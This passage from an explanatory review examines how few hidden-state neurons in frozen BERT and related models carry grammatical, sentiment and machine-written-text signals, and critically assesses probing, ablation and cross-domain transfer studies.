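| Semantic tagging | frozen | 330 | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| CCG supertagging | frozen | 330 | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Chunking | frozen | 750 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | fine-tuned | 30 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| QQP (same question?) | fine-tuned | 10 | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| MNLI (implication) | fine-tuned | 30 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
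| QNLI (answers the question?) | fine-tuned | 40 | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | fine-tuned | 190 | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| RTE (implication, small dataset) | fine-tuned | 320 | 69.7% | 68.6% |

Even for chunking, one can drop 92% of the neurons. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that sentence-level tasks need fewer neurons because the network condenses a sentence into a few high-level features, whereas word-level tasks require knowledge of every word. Fine-tuning explains the difference at least as well, because it can make even a single dimension an accurate classifier. Only the first four rows describe what the model learned in pretraining. The RTE figure is also fragile, because the test had 277 examples and the permitted loss of 3% amounts to about six of them.

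### Why a property can be both compact and redundant

Sato, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) measured the advantage of selected neurons over the rest in an experiment at Tohoku University, reported in *言語モデルの内部表現における文法情報の局所性について* ("On the locality of grammatical information in language models' internal representations"). They tested one model, Llama 3 8B, a generative model with 4,096 hidden-state dimensions per layer, on BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammatical tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, "Some glaciers are vaporizing" is correct and "Some glaciers are scaring" is not.

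The researchers ranked the dimensions of each layer by the gap between their average values for correct and incorrect sentences, divided by the gap's standard error. A probe on the top 40, about 1% of the layer, reached nearly 85% accuracy. Up to layer 15, a random set drawn from the other 4,056 dimensions had to be at least six times as large to match the top 40. It had to be about six times as large from there to layer 25, and three to six times as large after that.

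Sato and colleagues take this as evidence that grammatical information is localised, but it is equally good evidence that the information is redundant. The top 40 dimensions are enough for 85%, so the information is compact. But if 240 random dimensions match those 40, the 4,056 left over can be divided into 16 separate sets of 240, each of which should do about as well. One could therefore delete the top 40 and still have many replacements.

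A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose every neuron in a set has class averages that are d standard deviations apart, and the neurons' noise is independent. When a probe adds up k of them, the gap between the classes grows in proportion to k but the noise only in proportion to √k. The separation of the sum is therefore

D = d × √k

and the best threshold classifies a share Φ(D/2) of balanced examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 85% requires D = 2.07. A set of 40 neurons reaches it with d = 0.33, and a set of 240 with d = 0.13. The selected neurons need to be only √6, or about 2.4, times as informative as the others for the sixfold ratio to appear.

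In this model, one of the selected neurons alone would be right 57% of the time, and one of the others 53%. Real neurons share some of their noise, so each must be somewhat more accurate than this. But the model shows that a small set can be sufficient without any remarkable neuron, as long as its members are moderately better than the rest, and that large numbers of weaker neurons can replace it.

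Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in other generative models with even fewer neurons. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they trained L1-regularised probes on the hidden states of all layers together to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then retrained a probe on the selected neurons and tested it on BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler. Sets of about 10 neurons, or 0.01% of the total, still worked well. Random sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, although the selected neurons' advantage was largest for the smallest sets.

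In Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech tests on BERT, the lead of selected neurons over random ones likewise shrank from 12 points with 30 neurons to 4 with 100. Comparing sets of several hundred neurons, as the 2022 paper does, therefore makes the information in BERT look more evenly spread than comparing sets of 30 would. A classifier with only one neuron gains nothing from the redundancy because it cannot average out noise.

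## What does a full sparse-probe test on frozen BERT find?

Blicharz and Grunwald used most of the methods described so far to find which hidden-state dimensions of frozen BERT-base distinguish human-written text from text written by language models. About 50 of the 9,216 CLS dimensions were enough for 87–97% accuracy, depending on which model wrote the texts. But changing the top-ranked dimension almost never changed a probe's answer, and no dimension was selected for all six models in the study.

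### The texts and the two probes

The texts come from *RAID*, a public benchmark for detectors of machine-written text. To build it, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected human-written documents, gave their titles to 11 language models and asked each model for a text of the same kind. Blicharz and Grunwald used six domains: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news articles, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. Human and machine texts share titles, so topic does little to help a probe tell them apart.

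Two of the six models, GPT-2 and MPT-30B, are base models, trained only to continue text. The other four, GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Cohere Command, were also trained to follow instructions. All six date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models may leave different traces in their writing.

For each of these generators, the researchers took 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans. They ran up to 512 tokens of each text through BERT, recorded the CLS vector after each of the 12 layers, and standardised all 9,216 neurons.

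They then trained two probes. They used the first, an L1-regularised probe with C = 0.005, only to select neurons. The second, with an L2 penalty, used all 9,216 neurons and served as the performance ceiling. Five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds gave 15 fits per generator, and a neuron counted as stable if the L1 probe selected it in at least 12 of them. The researchers then trained a new L2 probe on the stable neurons alone.

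### About 50 neurons are enough

| Generator | All-neuron probe | Number of stable neurons | Probe on stable neurons | Above-chance share | Stable neurons in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 60 | 97.2% | 97% | 30% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 98.6% | 48 | 96.0% | 95% | 33% |
| MPT-30B (base) | 97.2% | 52 | 94.4% | 94% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 45 | 93.4% | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-2 (base) | 95.9% | 60 | 91.3% | 90% | 13% |
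| Cohere Command | 90.5% | 62 | 86.5% | 90% | 31% |

The stable sets contain less than 1% of the neurons, but probes that use only these neurons keep at least 90% of the all-neuron probe's above-chance accuracy. The information is therefore compact in the sense defined in the previous section.

The selection was also consistent. Two fits for the same generator had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 to 0.76, far above chance, but they shared most of their training texts. A preliminary sweep over other settings was a harder test because each fit used only 2,000 texts from a pool of about 10,000, so two random draws would share about a fifth of their texts. The index was still 0.46 to 0.62.

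The figure of 50 neurons is partly a result of how Blicharz and Grunwald chose the probe's setting. Among the settings that kept at least 50 neurons, they picked the one with the most consistent selection. With C = 0.001, the probe kept only 13 to 22 neurons and was even more consistent, at 0.81 to 0.93. With C = 0.05, it kept 283 to 642. They rejected the sparser settings because they wanted larger sets for their later experiments, and they didn't report the smaller sets' accuracy. So 45 to 62 neurons are enough to reach the accuracies in the table, but 20 might do nearly as well.

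The accuracies of the stable sets may also be slightly too high. The researchers selected neurons that recurred in 12 of 15 fits, and together those fits had used every text, including the texts later used to test the smaller probe. This leak probably matters little, because there were thousands of texts and only about 50 neurons.

### Different neurons for different generators

Layer 12 holds 30–36% of the stable neurons for the four instruction-trained generators, but 4% and 13% for the two base models. An even split across layers would put 8% there. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that BERT's last layer responds to something that instruction training leaves in a model's writing. They call this a working hypothesis because the comparison includes only two base models.

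Repetition is a simpler possible explanation. Dugan and colleagues used self-BLEU, which rises when texts reuse the same word sequences, to measure how repetitive each generator's texts are. Texts from GPT-2 and MPT scored 24 and 22, those from the four instruction-trained generators scored 9 to 11, and human-written texts scored 8. The probes for the base models may rely on signs of repetition that BERT already represents in earlier layers.

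The generators also share few stable neurons. The closest pair, Cohere and Mistral, have about 21 in common (a Jaccard index of 0.24). GPT-2 and MPT share 12. GPT-4 shares none with either base model, so no neuron is stable for all six generators. Seventeen neurons are stable for at least three, and ten of those are in layer 12.

This is evidence against a general-purpose "machine-written" neuron, but it isn't conclusive, because the L1 probe may have left a useful neuron off GPT-4's list as a duplicate. Testing the same neuron alone on all six generators would settle the question, but the study doesn't include that test.

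To see what the neurons respond to, the researchers took the ten with the largest L1 weights for each generator and compared their activations with four properties of the text: average word length, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and amount of punctuation. The strongest correlation for each generator had an absolute value between 0.41 and 0.54, and was usually with word length. These neurons therefore partly track surface features of the text, but none of the four properties alone explains most of the variation in their activations.

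Blicharz and Grunwald also conclude that the same neuron's activation rises with word length for one generator and falls with it for another. Their results don't support this, because the signs differ only between different neurons, as one would expect of a frozen model. The strongest correlation is positive for GPT-4 and LLaMA, both in dimension 308 of layer 12, and negative for Mistral and Cohere, both in dimension 531 of layer 5. The correlations also pool human and machine texts, so a neuron could correlate with word length just because one group uses longer words.

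In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already identified dimension 308 as one of two outlier dimensions in the same version of BERT. They switched off both, 308 and 381, by setting their final scaling factors and biases to zero in every layer. BERT's loss when predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas switching off two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. BERT therefore relies on dimension 308 for its ordinary task, so the neuron in that dimension, one of the few that recur across generators, is unlikely to be a dedicated detector of machine writing. The neuron's large values alone cannot explain its selection, because Blicharz and Grunwald had standardised the activations.

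### Swapping and averaging activations

Blicharz and Grunwald then tested how much the all-neuron probe depends on the selected neurons, this time using the 53 to 92 neurons selected in each separate fit.

The first test, activation patching, replaced the selected neurons' values in the stored vector of a human text with those from a machine-written text in the same domain. The other 9,100 or so neurons kept their values. A text counted as flipped if the all-neuron probe's output changed from "human" to "machine". The test was repeated with 20 random pairings of texts and with random sets of neurons of the same size.

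The second test, mean ablation, measured how much accuracy the all-neuron probe lost when each selected neuron's value was replaced with its average over the training texts.

| Generator | Flips: top neuron | Flips: top 5 | Flips: all selected | Flips: random set of the same size | Accuracy lost under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 points |
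| LLaMA-2-Chat | 0.07% | 0.14% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 points |
| MPT-30B | 0.04% | 0.14% | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06% | 0.20% | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.05% | 0.17% | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 points |
| Cohere Command | 0.13% | 0.58% | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 points |

Blicharz and Grunwald describe the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". Putting machine values into human texts flipped 10 to 16 times as many texts with the selected neurons as with random sets. Putting human values into machine texts flipped 0.65–5.74% of them, 7 to 12 times as many as with random sets. Mean ablation made almost no difference except for Cohere, whose texts were already the hardest for the probe to classify.

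"Easy" overstates the result, since 92–99% of human texts did not flip. In the study's worked example, swapping 62 neurons raised the probe's probability that a human-written news article was machine-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. The same set of swaps flipped only 47 of 750 human texts.

A little algebra shows what the flips measure. The probe adds up weighted activations, so swapping the neurons in a set S changes its score by

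change in score = Σ_(j in S) w_j × (donor's value of j − original value of j)

A text flips if this change moves its score across zero, so the result depends only on the probe's weights and the stored activations. A ratio between 10 and 16 means the selected neurons shift the all-neuron probe's score much more than random neurons do. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because both probes learned the same labels from the same texts.

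The algebra also explains part of the contrast between the two tests. With balanced classes, a neuron's overall average lies halfway between its averages for human and machine texts, so mean ablation moves the score half as far as a swap, on average. Suppose the selected neurons add −1 to the score of a typical human text and +1 to that of a typical machine text, while the other neurons add −4 and +4. A swap moves the human text's score from −5 to −3, and ablation moves it to −4. Neither changes the text's classification. Only texts whose scores start close to zero can flip, and a swap flips more of them.

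The tests also use different measures. The flip rate counts every changed answer in one direction, but accuracy stays the same if ablation corrects as many mistakes as it causes. Comparing 1.07% with 0.11 points therefore exaggerates how much easier it is to add the signal than to remove it. The signal is still redundant, because the all-neuron probe would lose far more accuracy if it depended on the selected set.

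Blicharz and Grunwald's most convincing evidence that the stable neurons are sufficient comes from reversing the ablation test. They set all neurons except the stable ones to their averages, which held more than 99% of the all-neuron probe's inputs constant. Without retraining, the probe still classified 82–97% of the texts correctly, depending on the generator.

All these edits changed stored vectors, so they test the probe and not what BERT itself computes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to patch activations while the model is running. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced a value in layer 5, the values in layers 6 to 12 still came from the original text, a combination that BERT might never produce.

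### What one neuron does

Swapping the top neuron alone flipped 0.02–0.13% of human texts, or at most one of the roughly 750 in each test fold. Swapping the top five flipped 0.09–0.58%. For MPT, the top five did no better than a random set of about 61 neurons, and for GPT-2 and Cohere they did worse than a full-size random set. The appendix gives no random baseline for one or five neurons, so it is unclear how much better the top neuron does than an ordinary one.

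These flip rates are weak evidence of how well one neuron could classify texts by itself. The L2 penalty spreads the all-neuron probe's weight over thousands of neurons, so even a neuron that was right 80% of the time might have too little weight to change many answers. The researchers also ranked neurons by L1 weight, which is an unreliable way to find the best single neuron.

Another appendix comes closer to a single-neuron test. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random machine text has a higher activation than a random human one. A useless neuron scores 0.5. They counted the neurons that scored above 0.7, or below 0.3 for neurons that fall on machine texts:

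| Generator | Neurons that pass individually | Neurons selected by L1 | L1-selected neurons that also pass (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 64 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 308 | 64 | 45 |
| MPT-30B | 784 | 61 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 238 | 58 | 38 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 15 |
| Cohere Command | 38 | 72 | 17 |

If a neuron's activations form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 64% with the best threshold. Every generator therefore has dozens or hundreds of neurons that are probably at least that accurate, with an above-chance share of 30% or more. But Blicharz and Grunwald don't report the best neuron's accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 67% that Matton and de Oliveira found for sentiment.

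The last column follows from the Jaccard indices in the appendix, which range from 0.05 to 0.19. Blicharz and Grunwald take these low values to mean that the two methods choose largely different neurons. For four generators, though, the index is low mainly because one list is much longer than the other, and about two thirds or more of the L1-selected neurons also pass individually. For GPT-2 and Cohere, most of the L1-selected neurons are weak alone and useful only in combination, so a single-neuron classifier would miss much of the information those sets provide.

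### Generators that the probe has not seen

For the transfer test, the researchers divided all 11 RAID generators into five families. They selected neurons and trained both probes on four families, then tested the probes on the fifth. To handle the larger training set, they lowered C to 0.001 and used at most 5,000 texts from each generator.

| Family left out | Neurons selected | All-neuron probe | Probe on selected neurons | Ratio of accuracies | Above-chance share |
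|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 125 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT | 91 | 98.2% | 88.8% | 90% | 80% |
| Mistral | 106 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 89% | 76% |
| MPT | 110 | 99.1% | 85.7% | 87% | 73% |
| Cohere | 119 | 88.6% | 76.3% | 86% | 68% |

Blicharz and Grunwald report 86–94% retention, which becomes an above-chance share of 68–88% if half of each test set is human-written. Half of the texts in the study's main samples were human-written, but the researchers don't give the proportion for this test. If 60% of the Cohere test texts were machine-written, always answering "machine" would score 60% and the above-chance share would be only 57%.

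On the LLaMA family, the all-neuron probe is wrong about 0.3% of the time and the smaller probe 6.3%, or about 21 times as often. On the Cohere family, the smaller probe makes about twice as many errors as the all-neuron probe. Still, its 76–94% accuracy on unfamiliar generators is far above chance, so the selected neurons carry information that several families share.

Some of the human texts in this test may also have been in the training data, because the six domains contain only about 11,000 human documents and each generator's sample draws on the same ones. Blicharz and Grunwald don't mention keeping the training and test texts separate. If the 7 to 10 training generators each contributed 2,500 human texts at random, about 84–92% of the human test texts would have appeared in training. Any overlap would probably help the all-neuron probe more, because it has many more weights for memorising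 texts. The selected neurons' true share could then be somewhat higher than the table shows.

The test also changes the generator but not the kind of text, since the training data already include all six domains. A change of domain can be much harder. Dugan and colleagues found that a detector called RADAR identified 99% of ChatGPT's book summaries but less than 1% of its film reviews. One possible cause, described by Borile and Abrate in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, is that some neurons in trained detectors encode peculiarities of a dataset.

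Blicharz and Grunwald's results vary by domain, even though they trained their probes on all six. For Mistral, swapping the selected neurons flipped 3.5% of human-written Wikipedia texts but only 0.6% of reviews. For GPT-4, the rate ranged only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

A probe that uses a direction can detect machine-generated text in domains it wasn't trained on. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on frozen Llama-3-8B, which is newer and much larger than BERT. When they trained on one domain and tested on another, the average AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 for each of four domains. They don't claim that the direction is universal. Because it combines many dimensions, its success doesn't imply that a few chosen neurons would transfer as well.

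## Does a BERT neuron keep its meaning and its accuracy in a new domain?

A neuron's apparent meaning often changes with the text that researchers use to study it. In frozen BERT-base, one hidden-state dimension seems to respond to questions about songs in one collection of text and to historical events in another. There is less evidence about accuracy. A sentiment classifier that uses a few hundred selected neurons can transfer from one product type to another slightly better than one that uses a whole layer, but the researchers never tested fewer than 100 neurons.

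### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 dimensions, or neurons, of the CLS vector after BERT-base's last layer. They passed 624,712 sentences through the frozen model from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences in a collection that gave it the highest values.

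The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list suggests a clear concept, but the three concepts are unrelated. The researchers say that many other neurons behave in the same way.

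Two people then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating ones or a random draw. As a further control, some sets contained the top sentences for random directions.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | They disagreed | Sentences that fitted a pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
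| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns are real in the sense that random sentences rarely show them, but they differ between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average may be based on far fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the four collections add up to 25, which suggests that the table counts sets of sentences rather than neurons.

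Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known failure of interpretation, in which people confidently describe a random direction from its top examples. With 25 sets, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for neurons. Still, it shows that a coherent list of sentences is not evidence that BERT reserves a neuron for the concept.

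### Why the patterns change

One of the three reasons Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its CLS vector with high accuracy, so the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space. The Quora question and the sentence from a novel with the highest values on the same neuron may therefore be far apart in that space.

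Another is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If a question about a song has the highest value on neuron 221, other questions about songs will have nearly the same vector, and therefore nearly the same value, and will fill the rest of the list. The list then has an obvious topic, although the neuron's value doesn't rise with that topic anywhere else.

To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions that the annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But both scores are tiny, so the claim that the patterns come mainly from clusters of similar sentences is slightly stronger than the measurement supports.

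A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

The last reason is human error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some people see patterns much more readily than others.

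Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, identify a further problem with reading only the top examples. Suppose a neuron in an image model activates for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" fits the three activating images as well as "pet" does, and only the other images show that "animal" is too broad. Similarly, the three Quora questions printed for neuron 221 all contain quotation marks, so "text with a quoted title" fits them as well as "the meaning of a song". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also warns against relying on top examples alone.

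A neuron that produces the illusion could therefore still be useful as a classifier. Its top ten questions are about 0.006% of the Quora collection, and a classifier with a threshold has to sort all the rest too. The neuron could have a confusing top ten and still take somewhat higher values on favourable texts everywhere.

### Global and dataset-level directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it steadily increases.

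They looked for global directions by counting words. For each neuron and collection, they sorted the sentences by the neuron's value and split them into five equal groups. They then checked whether a word's frequency rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. Two of the 120 possible orderings meet this condition, so the probability of it happening by chance is 1.7%. They used 915 words and word pieces that occurred at least 100 times in every collection, giving about 700,000 word-neuron pairs.

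| Number of collections in which the word rose or fell steadily | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One given collection | 23–30% |
| Two given collections | 7–11% |
| Three given collections | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Most of the links are therefore specific to certain collections. Only 6–8% of the pairs that passed in one collection passed in all four. But 1.9% is about 13,000 pairs, and chance would produce practically none. In most of these, the word moved in the same direction in every collection, so BERT has neurons with some stable meaning.

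The test probably underestimates how many links are stable. A word that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences per group, so sampling noise can easily break the sequence. This may also help explain why the most consistent items were common ones. The quotation mark changed steadily along 125 neurons, "can" along 120 and "is" along 99. The researchers did not test for a sentiment neuron, which would be very different from a neuron with a consistent relation to "can".

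The distinction matters for any classifier trained on one domain. A neuron that separates favourable from unfavourable film reviews may follow a global direction for sentiment or a direction that works only among film reviews, and its accuracy on those reviews would be the same either way.

### Neurons tied to phrases and kinds of text

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) ranked all their texts together instead of comparing collections. They ran 82 million sentences through frozen BERT-base and averaged each hidden-state dimension over the tokens in each sentence. Nearly all the sentences came from novels and Wikipedia, and the rest came from tweets, film reviews, newsgroup posts and news reports.

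For each of the 9,216 neurons, the researchers kept the 10,000 sentences that produced its highest values. They then used pattern mining, which automatically searches for frequent words, phrases and sequences of parts of speech, and named some neurons after the patterns they found.

| Name | Location | Contents of the top 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | Layer 3, dimension 740 | 91.7% of the words were nouns, including many people's names |
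| Social media | Layer 6, dimension 200 | 82.2% came from tweets; frequent words included "lol" and "haha" |
| United States | Layer 7, dimension 203 | Frequent words included "united", "states" and "election" |
| Positive | Layer 7, dimension 43 | 80.2% came from tweets labelled positive |
| Science | Layer 9, dimension 705 | 45.3% came from science newsgroups; frequent words included "species" and "genus" |

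Using 10,000 sentences instead of ten makes these descriptions much less dependent on a few odd examples. The evidence for the social media neuron is especially convincing, because tweets made up only about 2% of the sentences but 82% of its list.

The "positive" neuron is weaker evidence for a general sentiment feature. Positive tweets make up 80.2% of its top sentences, so it may respond to the cheerful, informal style of many tweets. The result doesn't show that it would respond to a favourable film review. Its most frequent three-word pattern was "Chapter Chapter Chapter", which is unrelated to approval.

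Sentence length is another possible cause. For six of the eight neurons that Oba and colleagues describe in detail, the top sentences average between 3.5 and 8.1 tokens, compared with 18.9 across the collections. An average over four tokens varies more than an average over 20, so short sentences reach the top of a list more easily under mean pooling.

These neurons may also explain why a threshold might fail in a new domain. If a neuron's value depends on both sentiment and the kind of text, its average will differ between tweets and film reviews, even when both have the same mix of positive and negative opinions.

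### Emotion neurons in four languages

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, tested a larger change, from one language to another. They used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa pretrained on text in 100 languages. Their version had been fine-tuned on English sentences with six labels: neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness. They gave it Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences and recorded the 768 dimensions of the CLS hidden state in layer 11.

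They standardised each neuron's values within each language and averaged them for each emotion. They called a neuron *polyglot* if its average for an emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages, and *monolingual* if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% monolingual. Arabic had 111 monolingual neurons, Japanese 98 and Slovenian 13.

Even so, average activations for the same emotion were strongly correlated between languages, from 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch to 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian. Both results can hold because the categories depend on a sharp cut-off. A neuron with averages of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would count as monolingual, although it responds to the emotion similarly in every language.

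The study supports the idea that some neurons keep part of their meaning across languages, but it provides little evidence about frozen BERT. Fine-tuning may have created the emotion neurons, and the model wasn't very good at the task, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the six labels) between 0.35 and 0.44. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure how accurately any one neuron classifies emotions. Even if they had, standardising within each language would have hidden a common reason for failure, because it removes any overall rise or fall in a neuron's values.

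### From books to blenders

Valipour, Lee and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing accuracy across domains in frozen BERT, in *Unsupervised Transfer Learning via BERT Neuron Selection*. They used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 labelled reviews per category. Training on one category and testing on another gives 12 pairs. They recorded the CLS vector after each of BERT-large's 24 layers, which gave 24 × 1,024 = 24,576 hidden-state dimensions to choose from.

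To rank these neurons, they trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the reviews by whether a neuron's value is above some threshold. They averaged each neuron's importance over 100 random samples of the training reviews. Then they trained a logistic regression classifier on the highest-ranked neurons and applied it to the new category. They used no reviews from that category to select neurons or train the classifier.

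An L1-regularised probe tends to drop one of two near-identical neurons, but a random forest can rank both highly because some trees use one and some use the other. The selected sets may therefore contain a good deal of repetition.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Average accuracy over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 in the last layer | 77.4% |
| 100 selected from all layers | 77.9% |
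| 300 selected from all layers | 81.0% |
| 500 selected from all layers | 81.5% |
| 700 selected from all layers | 81.1% |
| 1,024 selected from all layers | 80.6% |

Impressively, 100 neurons transferred as well as the whole last layer. The reason 500 did better is less clear. The selected sets differ from the last layer in that they can be smaller and they draw on all 24 layers.

With the set size held at 1,024 neurons, selecting from all layers instead of only the last improved accuracy by 3.2 points. Reducing the set to 500 added only 0.9 points. Most of the 4.1-point gain may therefore come from using earlier layers rather than from discarding neurons that hurt transfer. The random forest's choice among 24,576 candidates could also have contributed to the 3.2 points. Valipour and colleagues could have settled this with a classifier on all 24,576 neurons, on 1,024 random ones, or on the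 best 500 in the last layer, but they report none.

Their results on inference also suggest that the choice of layer matters. They trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from many genres, and tested them on SciTail, a dataset built from science exam questions. Accuracy was 62.7% with the last layer, 72.9% with 500 selected neurons and 73.2% with 1,024. Most of the neurons selected for this task came from the middle layers, so a classifier restricted to the last layer was at a disadvantage.

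One experiment seems to contradict this explanation, but its table may contain an error. When the researchers trained on three product categories and tested on the fourth, accuracy averaged 82.1% with the last layer, 85.1% with 500 selected neurons and 82.2% with 1,024 selected neurons. If these figures are correct, the whole gain came from using fewer neurons. However, the results for 1,024 selected neurons are identical to those for the last layer in three of the four categories, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two different sets of neurons.

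The improvement also varied widely across the 12 pairs. The 500 neurons beat the last layer in 11 of them, but three pairs account for more than half of the total improvement. The biggest gain was from electronics to books, where the last layer reached 62.6% and the selected neurons 73.8%. Transfer between similar categories was easier. For example, a classifier trained on DVD reviews with 500 neurons scored 81.2% on books.

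These accuracies are no longer competitive. *Graph Adaptive Semantic Transfer for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2022) lists results of about 88–93% for a domain-adapted BERT on the same 12 pairs. The 2019 experiment is still useful because it kept BERT frozen and varied the number of neurons. But it doesn't include a single-neuron classifier or give the accuracy within each training category, so it can't show how the gap between small and large sets of neurons changes in a new domain.

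### What the gap between one neuron and all neurons implies

On IMDB, Matton and de Oliveira's best frozen-BERT neuron was 67% accurate, and all 768 together were 88% accurate. That 21-point gap isn't enough to predict how the neuron would do on product reviews, because it could have two very different causes.

The other 767 neurons may hold general information about sentiment that the best neuron lacks, which would be just as useful for judging blender reviews. Or they may hold cues that work only for films. Product reviews also have such cues, since "quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but a complaint about a loudspeaker. An all-neuron probe trained on dishwasher reviews would learn that "quiet" is good, making it more accurate on those reviews and less accurate elsewhere.

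The accuracies below are invented. "Home" is the domain that supplied the training labels, and "away" is a new domain.

| What the neurons represent | One neuron, home | All neurons, home | Gap at home | One neuron, away | All neurons, away | Gap away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron carries a general concept | 88% | 90% | 2 | 86% | 88% | 2 |
| The neuron works only at home | 88% | 90% | 2 | 62% | 86% | 24 |
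| The whole layer's signal works only at home | 88% | 90% | 2 | 60% | 62% | 2 |
| The other neurons add cues that work only at home | 75% | 90% | 15 | 74% | 76% | 2 |
| The other neurons add general information | 75% | 90% | 15 | 74% | 88% | 14 |

The top three rows have the same results in the home domain, and so do the bottom two, so home-domain results alone can't distinguish the rows within each group. A small home-domain gap between the single-neuron and all-neuron probes shows that one neuron summarises what the all-neuron probe can use there, but it doesn't show that the information is general.

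A large accuracy gap in the original domain is just as ambiguous. If the other neurons mainly supply cues specific to films, the all-neuron probe will lose its advantage in a new domain, while the single neuron will lose little accuracy. In that case, rejecting the neuron for its 15-point deficit would mean discarding a feature that transfers well.

A small gap between the neuron and the full probe in the new domain is not enough to show that the neuron works there either. When the whole layer's signal fails, the neuron scores 60% and the full probe 62%. The neuron then has 10 of the probe's 12 percentage points above chance, or 83%, although neither classifier is much use. Readers need both accuracies to interpret that share.

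Real probes that use all of BERT's neurons do lose accuracy in this way, and how much they lose depends on the concept. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) used arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. They trained probes on frozen BERT and tested them on either the same topics or new ones. Macro-F1 fell from 56.9 on familiar topics to 43.0 on new ones when the probes classified an argument's stance as for, against or neutral, but only from 68.5 to 67.5 when they identified parts of speech. Sentiment is probably closer to stance, since people praise a novel and a toaster in different words. Radford and colleagues suggested something similar to explain their model's plateau on Yelp.

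Discarding neurons that carry domain cues can also improve accuracy in a new domain. Blicharz and Grunwald report that Borile and Abrate made a fine-tuned BERT detector of machine-written text more accurate on unfamiliar data by suppressing feed-forward units that tracked domain or style. But in Blicharz and Grunwald's own tests on frozen BERT, small sets of neurons kept less of the larger set's above-chance accuracy on unfamiliar text generators than on familiar ones, so the larger set transferred better.

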